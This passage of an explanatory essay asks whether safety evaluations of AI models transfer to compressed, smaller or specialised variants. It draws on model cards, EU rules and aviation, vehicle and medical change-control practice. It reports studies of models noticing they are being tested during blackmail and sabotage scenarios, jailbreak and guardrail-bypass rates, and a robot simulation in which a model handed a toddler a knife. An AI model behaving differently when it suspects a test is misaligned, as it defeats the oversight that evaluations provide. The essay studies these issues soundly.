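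Those figures are quite informative about preservation, because Google built this model from the predecessor it was compared with. But Google compared Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both built from Gemini 3 Pro, with small models from the previous generation, so the published changes don't show whether the smaller models kept Pro's behaviour. The cards also report only changes, not the rates themselves. A fall of 8.14 points could take violations from 9% to under 1%, or from 40% to 32%.

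Google refers readers of the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite card to the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite card for its safety policies and its approach to the content tests, and from there to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), first published eight months before the newest results. In both Flash-Lite cards, Google also warns that it has since improved its evaluations, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Readers therefore can't add up the changes from card to card to find out how far the latest model has moved from Gemini 3 Pro.

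### When the small model is the stronger one

The claim that a variant is no more capable than its parent is easiest to defend for plain compression, which usually reduces ability somewhat, as Apple's scores showed. It is harder to defend when a developer sells a newly trained model as the small member of a family, because "small" is relative to the models released around the same time, and a new small model can outperform an older large one.

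Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model was stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness, which includes the ability to tell when someone is testing it. In the biological and chemical tests, some experts got accurate, usable information from it at every step of both scenarios. Average scores were modest, and the experts had to push for certain details, so Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level. It did reach the alert threshold, a warning level set below the critical one, both here and in cybersecurity. Google wouldn't have learned any of this by citing Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, as it had for Flash-Lite a month earlier. The severe-risk section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* now refers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash assessment.

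It also matters how close the reference model is to the critical level. If it is far below, the developer can misjudge the ranking slightly without changing the conclusion. There is less room for error when the reference model has already reached the alert threshold. Google says Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached it in cybersecurity, in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents.

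Newer small models have also improved quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) gives the October 2026 model a score of 1620 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5, released a year earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Haiku 5.5 also got better at finding security vulnerabilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, the mid-priced Sonnet 5.5 beat Anthropic's flagship on one agentic coding test and was the first Sonnet with cybersecurity safeguards.

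Google's November releases make the categories even harder to separate. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks. Six days later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. A low price or a product name doesn't establish the ranking that the argument depends on.

Specialised variants are an even harder case because specialising a model is meant to make it better at something. A company that fine-tunes a model to translate menus has little reason to worry about this, but OpenAI describes *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released in November 2026, as a major leap in security research and more capable at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A general-purpose parent's cybersecurity score can't serve as an upper limit for a model like that. OpenAI published a separate system card for GPT‑6 Cyber.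 OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists biological tests run on its life-science model, including virology troubleshooting.

Speed can also change the ranking. Suppose that a large model solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts and its fast variant in 5% (invented figures). If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance per attempt. Twelve attempts give the large model a 93% chance and the variant 46%. But if the variant is so fast and cheap that an attacker can run it 100 times, its chance rises to over 99%. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore prefer the variant, even though a comparison with equal numbers of attempts would show that it is weaker.

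This objection is weaker when defenders can see failed attempts. OpenAI measures consistency in its cybersecurity tests partly because defenders can notice someone making many attempts. The objection is stronger for tasks that an attacker can try privately, such as looking for flaws in a downloaded program. A developer could address it by comparing the two models at equal cost or equal time, as well as at an equal number of attempts.

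### When the parent may be over the threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by carrying out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It used three kinds of test:

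- professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a security flaw to reach a hidden piece of text
- CVE-Bench, which tests how consistently it can find and exploit real flaws in web applications
- a cyber range, where it attempts a full attack on a simulated network.

OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Its previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed every threshold, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability and applied the safeguards as a precaution. It was already treating the model as High in biology and chemistry.

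A week later, OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a smaller version that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialised chips from Cerebras. The capability argument doesn't settle how to classify this variant, because a model weaker than a parent that may be above the threshold could be on either side of it. OpenAI could have treated Codex-Spark as High too, which would have been cautious but might have restricted it for no reason. Instead it made a new finding. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran baseline evaluations and that the model had no "plausible chance" of reaching High capability in cybersecurity or biology, but it doesn't include the scores behind that judgement.

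A new finding of this kind may take less work than the parent's evaluation. OpenAI requires strong results on all three cybersecurity tests for High capability, so a clear failure on any one would rule out that level for a small model, as long as the testers had made a serious effort to get its best performance.

OpenAI's Instant models are quick models for everyday chat. According to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, the company treated one of them as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry for the first time, and ran cyber range and self-improvement tests on that model itself. In July 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, and adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities.

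The same problem now arises at Critical, the level above High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't use Astra's results to show that a smaller GPT-6 model is below Critical. As flagship models cross more thresholds, developers can use the argument to clear a variant in fewer cases.

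### Behaviour that capability doesn't settle

Even where every premise holds, the conclusion is only about capability, and a capability ranking doesn't show which of two models refuses more reliably or is more honest. A variant can have less knowledge of viruses than its parent but share it more readily. It can also be worse at long tasks but lie more often about whether it finished them.

Defenders of the view reply that developers don't use it for those properties, and developers' documents largely support this. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, its small model from October 2025, reports new tests of dangerous capabilities, which showed that Haiku didn't need the stricter safeguards Anthropic applied to its larger recent models. It also reports results on refusals, bias and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues aims its developer and users would accept).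 Haiku gave a harmless response to harmful requests 99.38% of the time, compared with 99.29% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1.

According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted by CMSWire, the small model, Haiku, had a significantly lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour in the alignment assessment than either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1. Applying the larger models' results to Haiku would have understated its safety by this measure.

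For political bias, borrowing would have had the opposite effect. Anthropic asked for arguments on both sides of various issues and looked for differences in length, tone, hedging and willingness to engage. In standard mode, Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 both gave clearly lopsided answers 5.3% of the time. When Anthropic also included extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers, the figure was 10% for Haiku and 3.3% for Sonnet. Someone who used Sonnet's figure for Haiku would have understated the rate by a factor of three, and would have missed that this small model, unlike most earlier ones, did worse with extended thinking.

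Testing the variant itself can still leave doubt about how it will behave in real use. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a passage in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of alignment tests. The scenarios gave Haiku an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku often remarked that it was probably in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to represent how it would act in a real situation.

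Anthropic's later documents assess capability and alignment separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed, and separately reports that it shows no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows why the separate alignment finding is necessary. Sonnet 5 was less capable than Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low, but still higher than for earlier Sonnets.

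OpenAI also tests the behaviour of its newer small models directly. Its October 2026 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and deceiving users, and so does its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the July and August versions of the same models because both were in use at the same time.

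Developers haven't always done this. In 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI would not release a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That is a reasonable ground for skipping a test of severe risks if the company has already tested a stronger model, but not for leaving out refusal rates. The reply also doesn't cover copies that third parties compress.

### European rules on modified models

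European law addresses the related question of when a changed model brings new legal duties. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed obligations on providers of general-purpose models. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine providers from 2 August 2026.

A company that modifies someone else's model needs to know whether it has become a provider itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission offered an indicative test based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The company becomes a provider if

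K_mod > K_orig ÷ 3

where K_mod is the compute used for the modification and K_orig is the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate K_orig, it uses a fixed figure in its place. That figure is 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Compression uses far less computation than this limit. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit is 2.4 × 10²³. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends four hours quantizing the model performs at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹, roughly 1/17,000 of the limit. Most fine-tuning is also far below the limit.

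When the original provider makes the change, the guidelines generally treat everything it develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. The provider's duties continue through the model's life, and a compressed copy does not count as a new model.

In both cases the law groups the variant with the original, which resembles the view in this section. But the compute test only determines who has which duties, not whether the modified model is safe. Compute is a poor guide to safety because a short fine-tuning run can greatly change a model's behaviour.

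The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, is much closer to the capability argument. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security normally calls for independent outside evaluators, but waives this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a given risk. A reference model can qualify by going through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

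- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools and systems would be likely to raise the risk.

The benchmark condition is the familiar claim that the variant is no more capable than its parent. The last condition also covers tendencies and safeguards. A compressed copy could score lower than its parent on every benchmark and still not qualify if its developer knew that it refused less often and that this raised the risk.

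The Code is also more permissive in that a reference model doesn't have to be below a capability threshold, as long as its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. A small version of a model like GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore qualify in principle if it kept the safeguards that made its parent's risk acceptable, even though the simple capability argument fails for it.

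## The view that every build needs its own evaluation

The capability argument does not establish how a variant behaves. Ferrara, a professor of computer science at the University of Southern California, argues that an evaluation is valid only for the exact build that the testers ran. On this view, a 4-bit copy needs its own evaluation even if the developer thoroughly tested the 16-bit original.

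Ferrara argues that compressing a model changes the product, and that developers and regulators should treat it as a change. This isn't an argument against compression, which brings capable models to people who can't rent a data centre.

### The argument in steps

1. A build is a different function from its parent, so it gives different answers to some prompts.
2. Compression methods try to keep the model's ordinary behaviour, and safety behaviour is a small part of that.
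3. A method can therefore succeed by its own measure and still change how safely the model behaves.
4. So someone has to observe whether the safety behaviour survived.

The first step limits what the parent's score can prove. Suppose a judge labels every answer safe or unsafe, and let d be the share of prompts on which the parent and the variant get different labels. Then

|s_D(v) − s_D(p)| ≤ d

because each changed label moves the score by at most one prompt. If d is zero, the parent's score carries over exactly. For Kaya's 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, d was 9.6%, and Kaya had to run the copy to find out that the changes nearly cancelled out.

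Methods that use calibration text show the second step most clearly. Suppose, with invented figures, that one calibration sample in a thousand is a harmful request, and that harmful requests and other samples have the same average error. A different rounding doubles the error on harmful requests and cuts the error on everything else by 0.2%. Total error falls by about 0.1%, so the method would select the new rounding. Ferrara argues similarly about bias that better compression alone is unlikely to preserve fairness, because people choose calibration data to preserve capability.

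The argument is only that nobody can tell in advance whether compression will make a model less safe. Refusals might survive rounding as well as grammar does. Ferrara's own experiments support the argument. The compressed models kept refusing harmful requests but produced unprompted stereotypes in open-ended answers, which Ferrara hadn't expected.

### What Ferrara asks for

Ferrara's least demanding request is that every evaluation name the precision and configuration of the build tested. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, and officials reading an evaluation need to know whether it describes the model people actually use. Including this information in Google's Gemma 4 report would have shown whether the content tests covered the compressed mobile format.

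A label such as "4-bit" isn't precise enough to identify a build. In the builds Ferrara examined, the labels understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Even the exact number of bits isn't enough, as Kaya's MLX and llama.cpp copies showed. A developer could avoid the ambiguity by publishing a checksum (a short code computed from the file) and the name and version of the runtime software.

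Ferrara also wants developers to retest quantized builds for bias in open-ended answers, and certification tests to include long answers in more than one language. This takes more work, because someone has to run each build and judge its answers.

If an evaluation strictly covered only one artefact, most evaluations would be useless within weeks, because every update to the runtime software creates a new build. Some chips can also give slightly different outputs for the same input. Supporters of the view therefore need a rule for deciding which differences matter. Engineers in aviation, road vehicles and medicine have had to write such rules.

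### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance rather than binding law, sets objectives for companies seeking approval for a system.

Before it finishes testing the trained model, the company documents any optimisation after training that may affect the model's behaviour and assesses the effect, so the tests cover the optimised version. EASA's examples of such optimisation are pruning and quantization.

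The company then converts the model for the aircraft's hardware, which can mean removing parts used only in training and changing the file format. It may make further optimisations here only if they leave behaviour and performance unchanged, within tolerances it set beforehand. If an optimisation changes behaviour, the company has to deal with it in the earlier stage. EASA lists the choice of arithmetic among the optimisations that may be acceptable during conversion, so a new number format could belong to either stage, depending on how it affects the outputs.

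After conversion, the company tests again. It has to:

- list the properties that the model should keep, and verify that no step has harmed them
- run the test data through the inference model and explain any difference from the trained model's results
- check the inference model with sensor noise and in adverse conditions such as snow or fog
- test it on the target hardware, and then with the sensors and other systems it will work with.

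The company must also identify differences between the computers used for training and those used for these tests, such as different mathematical libraries, and assess whether they could affect the model. EASA waives this step if the company verifies all the model's properties on the target platform, so a company that tests the exact build doesn't have to show how closely another build resembles it.

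This is close to Ferrara's principle, with tolerances added. The two rounds of testing come from a W-shaped development process that EASA worked out with Daedalean, which develops AI for aircraft, and described in *CoDANN II* (2021). The rules are still developing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The 2024 paper also acknowledges that existing hardware guidance doesn't cover some peculiarities of graphics processors, the chips that run most large models.

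### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), is a specification for AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a system that detects traffic signs. The specification requires the developer to identify differences between the AI's development environment and the one where it will run, and to evaluate how they could affect the safety requirements.

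Hawkins shows how engineers derive such requirements. They start with the number of stop signs a vehicle may acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, then consider how many camera frames the system needs to recognise a sign and how far away the vehicle must start braking. In the example, the model must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

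The build therefore has to meet a fixed requirement, whether or not it matches its parent. A compressed copy that detects the sign in 96% of frames passes, even if its parent detects it in 99%. A perfect copy of a parent that detects it in 94% fails.

The hardware matters even if the weights stay the same. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds. In that time, a chip that processes 30 frames a second gives the model about 173 chances to detect the sign, while one that processes 10 gives it about 58. Both could meet the 95% requirement, but the slower chip gives the vehicle less evidence to act on, so the engineers would have to check whether 95% is still high enough.

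If the AI meets its requirements only for some inputs, the developer has to report this to the people responsible for the larger system, who can add other protections. For example, a build that fails only in fog might still be usable in a vehicle that slows down or hands over control in fog. The specification also covers changes after release, and ISO groups retraining with revalidation, reapproval and redeployment.

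### Medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for AI software that changes often. A 2022 law therefore lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

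The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer describe each planned change, set out how it will develop and test that change, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer links every change to a specific test and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

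One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer tested it with one camera and has a plan for extending it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer tests two new phones, finds statistically equivalent performance, and releases the software for them without asking the FDA again. To use a heat-sensing camera or offer the software directly to patients, it would need a new submission, because the plan includes neither change.

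In another example, a manufacturer retrains a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging, and the new version processes images 20% faster. The plan allows the update if sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above a set level. A developer could write a similar condition for a faster chat model, with refusal rates in place of sensitivity.

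The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Otherwise small losses could add up. If the allowed loss is 3 points, a product could lose 2 points in each of five updates and pass every comparison with its predecessor, but end up 10 points worse than the original.

The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that it also explains when a change still requires a new submission. A plan saves the manufacturer paperwork and waiting time, but the manufacturer still has to produce and pay for the test evidence for each change.

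These examples support the principle, but they come from fields where someone clearly controls the build. An aircraft supplier or device maker chooses the hardware, knows what the system is for and can't sell it without approval. A company that releases a chat model's weights doesn't control the copies other people make.

### Too many builds to test

Suppose a developer releases a model in four sizes, and people run each size in six formats, with three runtime programs, on five types of chip. That makes 360 builds, and an update to one of the programs adds another 120. No developer is likely to evaluate all of them thoroughly.

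One reply is to test only the popular builds. If ten of the 360 account for 90% of use, testing those ten covers most users with about 3% of the work. The websites that host the files already have download counts, but these don't measure how much people use each file. Builds would also go untested until they became popular.

Testing only the common builds works better for accidents than for misuse. A student who gets a stereotyped answer is probably using a common build, whereas someone looking for help with a weapon can pick whichever build refuses least. But that person could also fine-tune a downloadable model to stop refusing, so testing the rare builds might not prevent much misuse.

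The original developer could pay for these tests, but it might reasonably object to testing copies made by strangers. A hosting website could pay and pass the cost on to its business customers. Governments could also fund a public laboratory with taxpayers' money.

### Builds made by third parties

Ferrara's article doesn't discuss who should test a build made by someone other than the developer. A natural answer is whoever publishes it, since that person chose the method, the number of bits and any calibration text. The aviation and medical rules similarly make the applicant or manufacturer responsible for the evidence.

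But many publishers of compressed models are hobbyists who give them away, and they might stop if they had to pay for an evaluation. Users could then compress the original themselves, and nobody would test the result. These publishers also generally wouldn't have a provider's duties under the EU's compute test.

It seems more practical to give the main duty of testing to companies that build a model into a product. The pharmacy in the earlier example chose its 4-bit copy, earns money from the app and knows what its customers ask. It would pay for the tests and probably recover some of the cost through its prices. Hobbyists could be required only to name the parent model, the method and the software, and to state that they haven't tested the copy.

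The original developer can make these evaluations easier for everyone. If it publishes its test prompts, scoring instructions and the parent model's answers, a company with only the small build can still compare it with the parent. However, others could train their models to do well on the published prompts. The developer could also release compressed copies that it has tested itself, so that fewer people need to make their own. It would then do most of the testing.

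### The cost of repeated tests

The amount of work depends on the kind of test. Asking a phone build 1,000 questions with 300-token answers means generating 300,000 tokens. At the 23.7 tokens a second that a warm iPhone generated in the earlier experiment, this takes about three and a half hours, plus the time to judge the answers. A test in which biologists try to get dangerous help from a model takes weeks of their work.

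This makes it reasonable to match the tests to the change. EASA (2026) supports the general principle that assurance effort should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. A plan for a chat model, modelled on the FDA's, might look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New file type, same weight values | Compare answers with the parent's on a fixed set of prompts |
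| Rounding to 8 bits | Refusal tests, with harmless requests included |
| Rounding to 4 bits or fewer | The same tests, plus jailbreaks and open-ended questions in several languages |
| Pruning, distillation or further training | All tests of behaviour, plus dangerous capabilities that the training could have improved |

Under this plan, the capability argument could cover severe risks for most compressed copies, so they wouldn't need new expert tests. They would still need the refusal tests, which are inexpensive.

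Whoever makes a change would pay for the tests it requires, so a company that only converts a file would pay much less than one that retrains the model. But it is hard to judge how large a change is before testing it. GPTQ, for example, worked on one of Kaya's models and ruined another at the same number of bits. So even a plan that matches the amount of testing to the size of the change needs a quick check of every build. A later section discusses how small that check can be.

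## The view that safety lies in the narrow task and the surrounding system

Supporters of a third view claim that a model restricted to one task can do less harm, so many tests of general-purpose models don't apply to it. For example, the stop-sign detector in the ISO example can't explain how to make a nerve agent, whether it runs at 16 bits or 4, so nobody would run refusal tests on a compressed copy. Supporters also claim that safety belongs to the whole product. If so, neither the parent model's score nor a test of the efficient model alone can establish that a product is safe.

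### The narrow-task argument

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", even if the model inside is very capable. An engineer created that limit, and it holds however anyone trains or compresses the model.

In a given setting, the most harm a system can do with one output is set by the most harmful output it can produce. Removing possible outputs can lower this limit but never raise it. The limit doesn't depend on the model's weights, so nobody has to check whether compression preserved it.

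A general-purpose model's worst case limits a task-specific model's only if the setting stays the same and the new outputs are a subset of the old ones. A car's emergency system might have just two outputs, "brake" and "don't brake", but either one could kill someone at the wrong moment. A robot's motor commands aren't a subset of a chatbot's sentences, so the chatbot's worst case doesn't limit how much harm the robot could do.

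The effectiveness of a restriction also depends on what enforces it. The pharmacy in the earlier example could instruct its chat model to discuss only medicines, but a persistent customer might still get it to discuss other things. If the app instead has the model choose by number from 40 leaflets written by a pharmacist, ordinary code can reject any answer that isn't a number from 1 to 40. The pharmacy then no longer needs to test whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it does need to test how often the model picks the leaflet for the wrong drug. Fine-tuning the model on pharmacy questions would not provide the same restriction, because the model could still write anything. A later section covers how such training affects refusals.

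### Safety as a property of the system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for the second claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They point out that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email may just ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

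They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary laboratory biology, so a model guaranteed not to help attackers would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a compressed model can refuse requests exactly as often as the original model and still write just as many phishing emails. They would put most defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Those defences work equally well whether a model in a data centre, a model on a phone or a person wrote the email.

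Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than its title, since it mainly concerns misuse and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests whatever the context, such as requests for child sexual abuse material, and they still see some use in testing models. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's position, with its exceptions, is fairly close to this. Someone still has to check that the measures that belong in the model survive compression.

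Part of the essay's argument is also weaker now than it was in 2024. It held that information on making pathogens was readily available online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Google's 2026 tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash with biological and chemical experts make it harder to argue that a model's answers add little, even if the questions still look like ordinary biology.

Safety engineers were assessing systems for specific uses and conditions long before language models existed. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For example, an engineer assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety covers questions about a model in general, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

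### Gemini Robotics On-Device 2

Google uses both claims to explain the safety of a robot model that it released to selected testers in July 2026. The model takes in a written instruction, camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs numbers that control the robot's movements. Google built this efficient variant from its small Gemma models so that it can run on the robot itself.

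Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) states that restricting outputs to physical actions "inherently minimizes standard generative content risks". This narrow-task argument is sound for hate speech or weapon instructions in text. But Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) listed bias and jailbreaks among the risks of the previous version, which also produced only movements. The 2026 card doesn't repeat that list.

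Google tested the new model mainly on standing robots with two arms, and the card excludes risks from mobile robots and whole-body control. Google also tracked collision rates, motion quality and robustness in unfamiliar conditions for specific robots, but the card doesn't report the results. It does report task success on robots introduced late in training. With more training data, success rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on one robot and from 6.7% to 53.3% on another. These figures can't substitute for collision rates, because a robot can hit someone while completing a task successfully, and some failures, such as dropping a cup, can be harmless.

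For the rest, the company relies on the surrounding system. It recommends connecting the model to:

- a separate reasoning model that judges whether an action is safe in context
- low-level controllers that avoid collisions and regulate balance and force
- safety mechanisms in the robot's hardware.

The first layer is difficult to provide offline. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents On-Device 2 as a model for robots that must work without a network connection. But Google's reasoning model runs on Google's servers (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026), so a robot can't use it offline. The buyer has to find a reasoning model that fits on the robot or do without one.

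The same card forbids users to rely on Google's robotics models for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The models can stop when a person comes close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Preventing injuries therefore depends mostly on the controllers and hardware, which the robot's maker or buyer has to supply.

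Google has since announced a newer generation, on 10 November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, listed no card for it, and the July card was still the newest for an on-device robot model. The company did release a test of whether people can trick robots into unsafe behaviour. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, but that is a general-purpose model, so the figure doesn't describe On-Device 2.

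### What happens when a model leaves the cloud

A company that hosts a chat model can check every prompt and reply with separate classifiers (models that sort text into safe and unsafe), as large as it is willing to pay for. On a phone, the classifiers have to share memory and battery with the chat model. Several widely used classifiers have 7 billion weights or more, which take up at least about 3.9 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. The phone in the earlier example had 5 GB free and used 4.5 GB for the chat model, so it didn't have room for one of these classifiers as well.

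Account monitoring is harder to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a notable advantage of hosted models, and much easier than building safety into the model. An analyst who suspects an account can review hundreds of its requests together and may see a pattern that no single request reveals. The risk of losing the account or facing prosecution may also deter misuse. Nobody can monitor a model this way when it runs offline, and many people choose local models because nobody else can read their questions.

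Local filters are also slower to update. When a company fixes a hosted filter, the fix protects every user at once, but a phone keeps the old filter until it downloads the new one. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can delete the filter. A local safeguard can therefore protect a child using a homework app, but it won't stop a determined attacker who controls the device.

### The cost and errors of small safeguards

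Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, built a filter small enough to run on a phone. It has 15 million weights (about 30 MB at 16 bits) and is a twentieth the size of each of Apple's guardrail models. It checks each prompt before the chat model processes it and determines whether the chat model should answer. Because the filter is separate, it still works if compression or tampering has damaged the chat model's ability to refuse.

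On three phones, the filter took about 135 milliseconds on average, roughly the time a phone generating 13 tokens a second needs for two tokens, so a user would hardly notice. On the researchers' own test prompts, the filter had a false positive rate of 2.92% and a false negative rate of 1.61%. They then tried it with seven small chat models on 170 harmful instructions from other sources, as written and disguised with two kinds of jailbreak. On average, it removed at least 87% of the unsafe replies.

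Those 170 instructions were all harmful, so they can't be used to measure how often the filter would block ordinary questions. The filter also doesn't check the reply, so it would miss a stereotype in the answer to a harmless question, such as the landlord's question in Ferrara's bias test.

In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) surround a small model with more checks. Their system screens the prompt, identifies what the user wants, looks up supporting documents and checks the reply before releasing it. They tested it with Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They also tested the model alone and with NeMo Guardrails, a set of safety tools from Nvidia.

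| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 69.0% | 98.5% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| With SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 89.5% |

In this test, the model blocked fewer harmful prompts with NeMo Guardrails than without it, so adding a safeguard doesn't guarantee a safer system.

SAFESHIELD blocked more harmful prompts than the model alone, but also more harmless ones. Suppose an app receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the rates in the table apply. SAFESHIELD would stop about two more harmful requests and wrongly block about 900 more harmless ones. A bank might accept that for a tool that moves money, but users of a homework helper would probably switch it off.

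On another set of 400 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 15.75% of the time against the model alone and 0.25% of the time against the full system. The full system was also faster, taking 0.3 seconds per request instead of 2.5, because it rejected most of these prompts before the model wrote anything. Ordinary requests don't get this speedup, because the model has to write a reply, which then goes through the output checks. One of these checks has the model write several versions of its reply and compares them. On the example phone, each extra 200-token version would take another 15 seconds if the phone generated them one at a time.

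The system did worse on a more varied set of 600 cases that Zhou and colleagues designed to resemble real use. It handled 83% of them correctly, including 81% of harmful or adversarial requests and 70% of cases that depended on whether a reply was safe to release.

### Hazards that physical outputs add

Controlling a robot gives a model new ways to hurt people. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, presented both as written hypotheticals and as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing. In control of the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. These results show that a good score on written questions can be weak evidence of how the same model will behave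 in a robot. The researchers chose situations that would expose failures, so the rates don't predict how often accidents would happen in real homes.

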